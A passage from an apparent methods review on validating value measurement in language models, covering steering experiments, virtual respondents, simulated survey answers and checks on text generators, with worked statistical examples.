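Caban calls this a conceptual bound and says he hasn't proved it. He motivates it by treating each factor as a signal-to-noise ratio, but none of the measures he chose is one. One is an overlap between distributions, another depends on variances, and the third is agreement beyond chance, so their product isn't a share of any quantity. Agreement coefficients and intraclass correlations can also be negative, and two negative factors would give a positive product. Caban also gives no separate formula for V_total,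 so no experiment could show that V_total exceeded the bound.

The bound would be false if validity meant the share of correct answers. Suppose two stages each reverse a yes-or-no answer 30 per cent of the time, independently. Some reversals cancel out, so the final answer is right 58 per cent of the time, but the product of the two accuracies is only 49 per cent.

Caban does not compute a total for any existing benchmark. Three of the four he examines use a fixed rule as the judge, so there is no second rater to compare it with, and he found no suitable agreement figure for the fourth. His figures for the other factors are substitutes for the measures he defines. For a customer-service benchmark, he takes V₁ from the failure rate on airline tasks and V₂ from simulated customers in retail tasks. He also acknowledges that one of his figures for task generation reflects a judging fault, so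 multiplying all the factors could count that fault twice.

He addresses shared mistakes and recommends using a model from a different company for each stage. If the generator and scorer both misunderstand universalism, his bound would be too generous, because figures from other systems would not include their shared error. Two scorers with the same misunderstanding would agree perfectly when V₃ is measured between them, so he is right to ask for an independent human reference.

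Losses multiply when both stages use the same scale. Suppose a generator expresses universalism in 30 per cent of its texts without an instruction and in 80 per cent with one, and the scorer has the weak scorer's rates of s = .62 and f = .20. The instruction raises the hit rate from .326 to .536. This difference of .21 is the generator's change of .50 times the scorer's s − f of .42. The calculation holds only if s and f are the same for both sets of texts, and the researcher still needs outside evidence to know either factor.

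## Can simulated respondents show that a value test is valid?

Known-groups validation compares the scores of groups that should differ in the attribute a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its designers tested on church members and people who didn't go to church. Going to church isn't the same as having a favourable attitude towards it, but if the scale had failed to separate the two groups, its validity would have been in serious doubt. Cronbach and Meehl also expected the groups' scores to overlap, so perfect separation would have been a reason for doubt too.

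Age groups could serve this purpose for a questionnaire about people's values. In the European survey data that Han and colleagues used, people aged 20 to 39 score .26 below the overall average on conformity, and people over 80 score .51 above it. A new conformity scale should show a similar rise with age. That result would mainly show that the new scale agrees with the PVQ, because the survey used the PVQ to measure conformity.

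Language models have no comparable groups, because nobody knows in advance which models are more benevolent. In Value Portrait, the September 2024 version of Mistral Small scored −.22 on benevolence, and the January 2025 version scored +.92. The newer model may be more benevolent, or some other change between the versions may have affected the score.

### Steering as a substitute for known groups

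Researchers can create their own groups by steering a model towards a value, and then compare its score with the unsteered model's. This is cleaner than comparing churchgoers with other people, who also differ in age and upbringing, because the two versions of the model differ only in the steering. But they have to assume that the steered version expresses more of the value.

If the score doesn't rise, the steering may have failed, the items may measure something else, or the model may already have been near the top of the scale. If it rises, the test may have detected more benevolence, or the model may have matched words in the items to words in the prompt.

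Suppose a researcher thinks a test has a 50 per cent chance of being valid. Suppose also that a valid test shows a rise 90 per cent of the time when the steering works and 20 per cent of the time when it fails, and that an invalid test shows a rise 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability, after each result, that the test is valid.

| Situation | Score rises | Score doesn't rise |
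|---|---|---|
| Steering works half the time | 73% | 36% |
| Steering certainly works | 82% | 11% |
| Steering certainly works, but an invalid test rises 80% of the time because its items echo the prompt | 53% | 33% |

Checking the steering makes a failure much more informative, since it lowers the probability from 36 to 11 per cent. If the items echo the prompt, however, a pass is still unconvincing without evidence that the target value's score rises more than the scores of other values, and that it rises on items that share no vocabulary with the prompt.

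### GPT-4o steered towards benevolence

Han and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards each of the ten values with a short profile saying that it held the value, for example benevolence, and defining it. The target value's score rose every time, but often less than another value's score did. The last column of the table lists the steering targets that produced a higher score on the row's value than steering towards that value did.

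| Target value | Change in its score | Largest rise in any score | Targets that raised this value more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +.66 | Universalism, +.66 | None |
| Benevolence | +.11 | Security, +1.08 | None |
| Conformity | +.38 | Security, +.45 | Tradition, security, benevolence |
| Tradition | +.70 | Conformity, +.75 | None |
| Security | +.56 | Self-direction, +.84 | Benevolence, universalism, tradition |
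| Power | +.55 | Power, +.55 | None |
| Achievement | +.19 | Self-direction, +.63 | Power |
| Hedonism | +.77 | Hedonism, +.77 | None |
| Stimulation | +.33 | Hedonism, +.67 | None |
| Self-direction | +.48 | Self-direction, +.48 | Security, achievement |

The target value rose most in only four of the ten cases. Han and colleagues attribute the benevolence result to GPT-4o's shallow understanding of that value.

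A known-groups comparison, however, tests which group scores highest on a single scale. Six values pass by this standard, including benevolence. Steering towards benevolence produced a higher benevolence score than steering towards any other value, and the other nine prompts lowered that score by an average of .35.

Part of the odd result seems to come from giving GPT-4o any profile at all. Han and colleagues also gave it 25 demographic profiles, such as an age group or a religion, that didn't name a value. All 25 lowered benevolence (by .45 on average) and raised security (by .33 on average). Compared with these profiles, the benevolence prompt raised benevolence by .56 and security by .75. Security still rose more, but the gap is much smaller than between .11 and 1.08.

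There was also little reason to expect the unsteered model's benevolence score to change, since benevolence was already the highest of the ten scores in all three dated versions of GPT-4o that Han and colleagues tested, at .53 to .79. A profile may pull the model away from its usual role as a kind assistant, and the word "benevolence" may then do little more than return it to that role.

The items could also be flawed. In one, a man who has become a vegetarian does most of the cooking, and his wife would sometimes like him to cook meat for her. The reply says that she should respect his comfort or cook more herself. People's agreement with this reply correlated at .32 with benevolence and .35 with power, so Han and colleagues' rule puts it in both scales. A model steered towards benevolence might well reject the reply because the man could do his wife a small favour, which would lower the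 model's benevolence score.

Centring subtracts the same amount from every score, so it can't have caused the gap between security and benevolence. Replies that count toward both scores would narrow the gap, since they move both in the same direction.

Han and colleagues don't consider whether faulty test items could explain their results. The prompt for power raised scores for achievement and lowered scores for universalism, which they took as evidence that GPT-4o understands how values relate, but the prompt for benevolence mostly raised scores for security, which they took as evidence that GPT-4o misunderstands benevolence. Both conclusions assume that the items are correct, so no steering result could have counted against the items.

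We can't tell from the published scores which of the two explanations is right. GPT-4o often missed the target value when asked to write replies that expressed it, so it is plausible that steering failed here too. Han and colleagues could have asked the steered model for advice and had readers judge whether the advice was more benevolent. If readers saw a clear increase that the test had missed, the test items would be the more likely cause.

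### Screening items with virtual respondents

Simulated respondents can also help researchers choose items, and this use is easier to check because real people can answer the same items. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models write new items for the ten values and for two sets of personality traits. They then used simulated people's answers to select the best items.

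Lim and colleagues' method assumes that a person's answer depends on their circumstances as well as their traits. An extravert would normally agree with "I like attending social events", but one who already has plenty of friends might not. They call such circumstances mediators, although they acknowledge that some only change how strongly a trait affects an answer. A good item should still reflect the trait when the mediators vary.

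The procedure for each value has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 lists characteristics that might lead a person who holds the value to answer unexpectedly. In one version, it works through the categories of a psychological theory, such as goals, beliefs and feelings.
2. The researchers insert one of these characteristics into each of 500 short personal descriptions, which contain details such as "I enjoy dance". Each prompt also says that the person highly values, for example, tradition, and defines the value.
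3. GPT-4.1-mini predicts how each person would answer the new items and the official items from the 40-item PVQ. It answers every item twice, with the options in opposite orders.
4. The researchers correlate the answers to each new item with the average answer to the official items for the same value, and keep the items with the highest correlations.

To check the selection, the researchers had 76 people answer the new items and the PVQ. The table shows the correlation between the selected items and the official scores in this human sample, averaged over the ten values.

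| How the items were chosen | Average correlation in people |
|---|---|
| At random | .258 |
| Virtual respondents, mediators listed freely | .313 |
| A language model rated the items directly | .332 |
| Virtual respondents without mediators | .333 |
| Virtual respondents, mediators based on the theory | .347 |
| Best possible choice from the new items | .432 |
| Official PVQ items | .605 |

The best method achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. Most of that gain didn't depend on mediators, which raised the correlation by only .014. Asking a language model to rate the items did almost as well as the full simulation.

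The freely listed mediators worked best for both sets of personality traits, but for values they did worse than using no mediators, so a researcher who chose the method by its results on personality would have picked worse value items. Psychology graduates also doubted that the theory-based mediators would often change a person's behaviour, rating the likelihood at 2.81 out of 5 on average across the three sets of traits. The method's small advantage may therefore have little to do with its account of how people answer.

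The official items' .605 probably exaggerates their lead, because the published formula includes each official item in the score it is correlated with. Even four unrelated items would each correlate at .50 with their own average. But the best possible choice from the new items reached only .432, so better screening couldn't have fixed all the weaknesses of the generated pool.

The simulation also differs from a known-groups test because all 500 respondents for a value are told that they hold it strongly. Their answers vary only because their personal details do. A high correlation therefore means that answers to a new item and to the official items vary with those details in similar ways. This can help find a replacement for an official item, but it doesn't show that answers to any of these items depend on the value.

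Lim and colleagues also tried a version closer to known groups, in which half the respondents valued the trait and half opposed it. For Schwartz's values, the selected items' correlation in people was .349, almost the same as before. Nearly any item that is obviously about a value will separate respondents who hold it from those who oppose it, so the comparison may not help much in telling good items from mediocre ones.

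Researchers can use virtual respondents to shorten a list of candidate items before paying people to answer them. They still need the human answers to show that the selected items work, and those answers show this only for people.

### A value system built from steered models

Steering can affect which values a study finds and how well a test measures them. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* derived its five value dimensions from 33 models, each steered with 21 prompts that anchor it to a value. The researchers treated the 693 model-prompt combinations as separate respondents. Language models extracted value words from a large collection of model-written text and scored each combination's answers on those values. A statistical analysis then grouped the values whose scores tended to rise and fall together.

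The groups were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Their alphas ranged from .72 to .96, but only after the researchers removed some values to make the groups clearer and more consistent.

Steering solved a practical problem, since 33 models are too few for a reliable analysis of so many values. But it also means that two values can correlate because the prompts moved them together. If steering accounts for the same share of variance in both values, and the models' own differences account for another equal share, then, ignoring any remaining common influences,

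correlation over all combinations = share from prompts × correlation across prompts + share from models × correlation across models

Suppose prompts account for 60 per cent of the variance in equity and adventure scores, and models for 20 per cent. The models' own scores on the two values are unrelated, but prompts that raise one tend to lower the other, with a correlation of −.80. Across all combinations of prompt and model, equity and adventure would correlate at .60 × −.80 + .20 × 0 = −.48. An analyst could conclude that the two values conflict in language models, although models that score higher on equity by default don't tend to score lower on adventure.

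The main results pool all 693 combinations, so they don't show how much of the structure came from the prompts. The researchers could find out by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and checking whether the same groups remain. If the groups disappeared, the original groups would still be informative about which values models treat as compatible when playing a role, but they wouldn't show how the models differ without steering.

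A further check on half of the data gave mixed results. The comparative fit index (CFI), which normally runs from 0 to 1, was .68 for the new system and .23 for Schwartz's ten values. Researchers usually want at least .90, so neither fitted well. On RMSEA, where lower is better and .08 is a common limit, the new system scored .12 and Schwartz's ten values .11. This check also can't rule out an effect of steering, because any way of dividing the 693 combinations in half would leave the two halves sharing models, prompts or both.

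The five dimensions correctly predicted the safer of two models 87 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for Schwartz's ten values and 81 per cent for his four broader groups. The values and the safety scores came from the same benchmark, as in Ye and colleagues' safety test, so this result is stronger evidence that the dimensions help predict safety on that benchmark than that their structure is valid.

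### Simulated employees compared with real ones

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited simulated survey answers by giving 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models answered the same 68 questions as the employees, about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change at work. The real answers came from 263 people Šarkauskaitė had surveyed in spring 2020.

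The models would have passed a rough known-groups test. When the researchers switched only a profile's job role between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by .49 of a human standard deviation, while the real groups differed by .46. For education, the answers moved by .33 and the real groups differed by .44. The human sample is small, so the close match for job role may be partly luck, but the models reproduced the direction of these differences.

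The models did much worse on the structure of the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the engagement questionnaire's factor structure in the models' answers with that in people's answers. For 10 of the 37 models, the match was no better than expected from shuffling the items. This could happen if a simulated employee who seems engaged gives high ratings to every item, whichever aspect of engagement it covers. Such answers can't show whether the questionnaire's scales measure different things.

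The researchers also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attribute influences another through a third, that were absent in the human data. Four of them appeared in the simulated answers. A statistical model trained on simulated employees predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average for everyone (R² of −.14), while one trained on real employees explained 28 per cent of the variance.

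On an index that combines six kinds of similarity to the human data, the best language model scored .81. A standard statistical method that imitates the distributions and correlations in other people's answers scored slightly higher, at .82, without a language model. The real answers of the people being simulated scored .89.

None of these questionnaires measures Schwartz's values, so the audit's error rates don't apply to the PVQ. Models may simulate answers to value questionnaires better, because psychologists have published so much about the PVQ and the Schwartz circle. The models Rozen and colleagues tested reproduced the circle when prompts assigned them values. But a model that has learnt the theory may give answers that fit it better than people's answers do. For example, the PVQ failed to separate power from achievement in the 2012 survey, and simulated Germans who answered as Schwartz's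 theory predicts would have hidden that failure.

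## How can a researcher check a generator before relying on it?

Psychologists who show people a video to make them anxious need evidence that it did. They usually measure anxiety both in the people who saw the video and in a comparison group. This is called a manipulation check. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* explains that such a check can also test whether the video changed any other psychological attribute. A researcher who instructs a model to express benevolence likewise needs evidence that the text became more benevolent and that it didn't also become more conformist.

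Psychologists often skip this step. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* summarises Chester and Lasko's review of 348 manipulations from 49 social psychology articles. For 48 per cent of the manipulations, the only support was that they looked reasonable, and only a third came with a manipulation check. Some checks also measure the wrong thing. People who have just recalled a time when they lacked control may report how they felt then rather than how they feel now. Asking a generator whether its own text expresses benevolence has a similar weakness, because the answer may repeat the instruction it was given.

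A check can also interfere with the experiment. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that asking people about their state can start mental processes that would not otherwise occur, and so strengthen or undo the effect under study. If a researcher asks a language model which value a reply expresses, the question becomes part of the context for the model's next answer. The researcher should therefore check the texts separately, before the subject model sees them.

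### Fix the use, the criterion and the pass mark

A researcher first needs to decide how the generated text will be used, because the use determines the criterion for checking the generator. It is enough for readers to recognize the value in training texts, but not in test items that people will rate.

The researcher should then choose the exact prompt, because small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Before generating their 14,784 actions, Shen and colleagues had two AI researchers judge 80 texts from each of eight prompts. For four of the prompts, between 44 and 51 per cent of the texts were correct, and for the other four, between 88 and 92 per cent were. The best prompt's score is usually partly due to luck, so the researcher should test that prompt again on new texts.

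The researcher should also set the pass mark before anyone reads the texts, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the generator achieved is good enough. The mark depends on how many wrong labels are acceptable for the intended use.

Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals. Desai and colleagues found that some researchers discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and others reran a model until it gave a usable answer. If a generator refuses to argue for power but never refuses to argue for benevolence, discarding the refusals hides one of its main faults. Counting each refusal as a miss avoids this.

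### Generate texts for every value, its opposite and no value

The generator should write texts for all ten values, even if the researcher needs only one. Suppose readers find benevolence in 90 per cent of the texts meant to express it. That result is less impressive if they also find benevolence in most of the texts meant to express security.

Texts generated without a value instruction show what the generator writes by default. *'It's not just immoral!'*, a psychological study of moral judgement, included similar controls. It described 59 bad behaviours that each broke mainly one moral or social norm, and two behaviours that broke none. Two controls are too few to estimate how often a value appears by default, so a researcher checking a generator needs about as many texts without a value instruction as texts for each value.

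The generator should also write texts that reject each value, such as advice against helping a neighbour when it is inconvenient. These texts reveal scorers that respond to any mention of a value, whether the text supports or rejects it. They also show whether the generator can argue against a value at all, since some models hardly argue against benevolence.

All the texts should answer the same set of questions and have similar lengths and styles. If the power texts are short and blunt while the benevolence texts are long and gentle, readers and scorers can tell them apart by length and tone alone. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that the designers of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are short descriptions of moral violations, dealt with this problem by controlling sentence structure, complexity and references to social groups.

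Value names in a text can also reveal which value the generator was asked to express. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed their scorer to ignore these names and rate only the recommendation, the actions and the reasoning. Under their instructions, "this supports benevolence" is not evidence of benevolence unless the response recommends caring for or helping specific people. The rule is sensible but works only if the scorer follows it. Removing the names before anyone scores the texts is safer, and it also prevents a classifier trained on the texts from learning the names instead of the values.

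### Ask readers who don't know the target

Readers should be able to consult Schwartz's definitions throughout. For each text, they choose the main value from all ten or answer that there is none. They then say whether the text supports or opposes that value, and how strongly. Without the strength rating, a faint trace of power would count the same as a caricature of a status seeker. Researchers should also tell readers, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, to set aside whether they agree with the advice and how much they care about the value themselves.

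Shen and colleagues used an easier test for their final check. They recruited 27 people from nine countries, told them which value each action was meant to support or oppose, and asked whether it did so accurately. A reader who already has benevolence in mind might well approve advice to help a neighbour for fear of what others will think, but would have more reason to consider conformity if asked to choose among ten values.

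Their sample was also too small to show which values the generator handled well. The 90 actions came from 112 combinations of a value and a stance, fewer than one each. The results for individual countries are almost as uncertain. The annotators approved seven of ten actions for Egypt and all ten for Germany, but seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 40 to 89 per cent.

Several people should read each text, because individual readers make mistakes. Suppose that every text clearly carries its target value and that each reader independently recognises it 78.1 per cent of the time, the rate at which annotators matched the reference labels of Chetvergov and colleagues. A majority of three readers would then miss the target in 12 per cent of the texts, and a majority of five in 7 per cent, even though the generator had made no errors.

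The researcher should publish the full table of intended values against the values readers found, including the texts on which no majority of readers agreed. A single hit rate doesn't show whether the misses went to a neighbouring value or were spread over all ten, and these problems need different fixes.

### Cross two generators with two scorers

Readers can label only a sample, so the researcher will usually want a scorer for the rest. Using at least two generators and two scorers, from different model families, makes it easier to notice when a scorer favours text from its own family.

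*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports a partial check of this kind. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three human annotators and of Qwen3.6-plus, a model from another company. They calculated the correlations for each value separately, then averaged them. A good average can hide a value that the scorer rarely recognises, so anyone checking a generator should also publish the figures for each value.

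A correlation over all values can also be misleading, and it is an easier test than the table of intended and recognised values. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the scorer's ratings correlated with human readers' ratings at .48, but the ratings covered both relevant and irrelevant values, so a scorer could reach part of that correlation just by recognising the topic.

Models score texts more consistently when they compare them than when they rate them one at a time. Kim and colleagues had several models score the same texts from −10 (strongly against a value) to +10 (strongly for it). With direct ratings, the sign of the score changed between models 48 per cent of the time. When the models ranked the texts against each other and the researchers calculated scores from the rankings, this fell to 29 per cent. That is still too high for a researcher to rely on one model's score to tell whether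 a text supports a value.

### An invented study

Suppose a researcher wants to train a classifier on generated advice, which calls for the reader criterion. Generators A and B, from different companies, each write 400 replies for every value. Readers label a random 80 of these for each value, together with 20 replies that reject each value and 80 replies written without a value instruction. This comes to 1,080 replies per generator, and five readers label each reply. The 80 replies for a value each answer a different question, so one unusual question can't affect many of them.

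The researcher can tolerate wrong labels on up to a quarter of the training texts. A value therefore passes if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its hit rate is at least 75 per cent. With hit rate p and n texts, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With 80 texts, a value needs at least 68 hits to pass. If readers would recognise the target in 90 per cent of a generator's texts in the long run, the value passes about 95 per cent of the time. At a long-run rate of 75 per cent, it passes about 2 per cent of the time. Even a generator with a long-run rate of 90 per cent for all ten values would fail on at least one in about 43 per cent of such studies, so it makes sense to accept or reject each value separately.

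The table shows three rows of the results for generator A. A reply gets a value's label if at least three of the five readers chose that value and said the reply supports it.

| Instruction | Benevolence | Universalism | Conformity | Other seven values | No value or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express benevolence | 70 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Express universalism | 28 | 44 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| No value instruction | 26 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 24 |

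Benevolence passes with 70 hits, a rate of 88 per cent with an interval from 78 to 93 per cent. The researcher can use A's other benevolence replies as training texts and expect 7 to 22 per cent of the labels to be wrong. This result doesn't cover other topics, a reworded prompt, a later version of A or replies against benevolence. Readers found that only 11 of the 20 replies meant to reject benevolence did so.

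Universalism fails, with 44 hits, a rate of 55 per cent (interval 44 to 65 per cent). Most of the misses express benevolence, so a classifier trained on these replies would learn to confuse the two values. But the instruction to express universalism raised its rate from 4 to 55 per cent, nearly as large an increase as the benevolence instruction produced, from 33 to 88 per cent. The researcher can therefore still report that A responds to a request for universalism.

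Two scorers also label the universalism replies:

| Share of universalism replies in which universalism was found | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 55% | 74% |
| Scorer 1, from the same company as A | 66% | 63% |
| Scorer 2, from the same company as B | 52% | 67% |

Each scorer ranks its own company's generator higher. Without the readers, the researcher couldn't tell which ranking was right. The readers, like scorer 2, rank B higher, but B's 59 hits out of 80 are still below the pass mark.

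The human labels also show how scorer 1 goes wrong on A's replies. It found universalism in 40 of the 44 replies where readers found it, a detection rate of .909, and in 13 of the other 36, a false-positive rate of .361. Among the 320 replies that nobody read, it found universalism in 211, or 65.9 per cent. Correcting for its errors gives

(.659 − .361) / (.909 − .361) = .54

The corrected estimate of 54 per cent is close to the readers' 55 per cent, whereas the raw figure was much too high. The corrected estimate's interval runs from 36 to 73 per cent, so it is less precise than the readers' count. The scorer is more useful for monitoring later batches from A. If it suddenly accepts far more or far fewer replies than before, readers should look at a new sample.

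### What it costs to ask people who hold the value

If the researcher wanted to use the benevolence replies as test items for people, the readers' judgment would not be enough. A sample of the replies would also have to pass the holder criterion, and testing this takes about 85 raters per reply if the true correlation is .3.

Han and colleagues paid their raters £9 an hour. The costs below assume that a judgement takes 30 seconds under either criterion, and that each rater in the holder check also spends three minutes on the PVQ for every 35 replies. They leave out website fees and the time needed to teach readers the ten values.

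| | Reader check | Holder check |
|---|---|---|
| People per reply | 5 | 85 |
| Paid time per reply | 2.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Cost per reply | £0.38 | £7.47 |
| Replies checked for £405 | 1,080 | 54 |

The holder check costs about twenty times as much per reply, so it makes sense to run the reader check first and the holder check only on a random sample of the replies that readers recognised. If the sample is meant to show whether the generator's replies generally appeal to people who hold the value, the average correlation over all 54 replies is far more informative than the correlation for any one of them. A researcher who needs to trust individual replies has to run the holder check on each of them.

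### What to do when a generator fails

The researcher now has no generator that passes the check for universalism. A better prompt may help, such as one explaining that universalism concerns people outside one's own circle, but the new texts would also need to be checked. There are also four ways to proceed without a better generator.

A researcher can filter the texts, keeping only those in which a scorer finds the target value. In the invented study, scorer 1 accepted 53 of the 80 universalism replies that readers had labelled, and 40 of those 53 did express universalism. Filtering would therefore raise the share of correct labels from 55 to 75 per cent. But it favours texts that the scorer can easily recognise, so the remaining texts are likely to be more stereotyped than ordinary writing. It also removes more texts for some values than for others. When Chetvergov and colleagues kept only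 texts that two models labelled the same way, they retained 58 per cent of the texts that the first model had labelled as power, but only 19 per cent of those it had labelled as stimulation.

A filter can't remove a mistake it shares with the generator. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept a scenario only if each side's main value matched one of the two requested values. But the models that wrote the scenarios (GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini) were closely related to the models that filtered them (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini). Having people filter the texts avoids this problem but costs more.

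A researcher can also keep all the texts and label each one by the values people find in it. The 28 benevolent replies to the universalism instruction would then count as benevolence. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, psychologists did something similar with 390 short episodes. At least 100 people rated each episode, and the ratings included its relevance to each of five moral concerns. The researchers then grouped the episodes by these ratings. Rating each text on several values also shows when it expresses more than one, which a single label would hide.

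When texts are labelled by measurement, some values will have more texts than others, because the researcher no longer controls how many there are for each value. In Value Portrait, the most common value has 3.69 times as many items as the rarest, and Han and colleagues report larger ratios for ValueNet (9.76) and FULCRA (18.40). The relabelled texts may also keep traces of the original instruction. For example, benevolent replies that the model wrote when asked for universalism may mention equality more often than other benevolent replies, and a classifier could learn to associate equality with benevolence. If the labels come from correlations with raters' values, some will also be due to chance.

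The researcher could instead use text written by people, which avoids the habits of a particular model, but people also find some values easier to illustrate than others. For the *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, researchers asked people to find video clips that showed particular moral concerns. Only 74 of the 742 submissions met the criteria. These included 17 clips about care and 15 about fairness but only 3 about liberty, so the researchers searched for more clips themselves. The subject model may have seen text from public sources in training, and the values in such text may correlate with topic, for example if most of the tradition texts come from religious forums. People who write texts on request can also confuse benevolence with universalism, so their texts need the same reader check.

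The easiest option is to make a less specific claim. Readers found one of the two self-transcendence values, benevolence or universalism, in 72 of the 80 universalism replies (90 per cent, interval 81 to 95 per cent). The replies would therefore pass if the researcher labelled them "self-transcendence" instead of "universalism". Because the researcher would be choosing this label after seeing the results, a new sample should also pass under it. The label would still hide the fact that more than a third of these replies are about helping people one is close to. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise concern for others, but a researcher couldn't use it to tell whether that concern extends to strangers.
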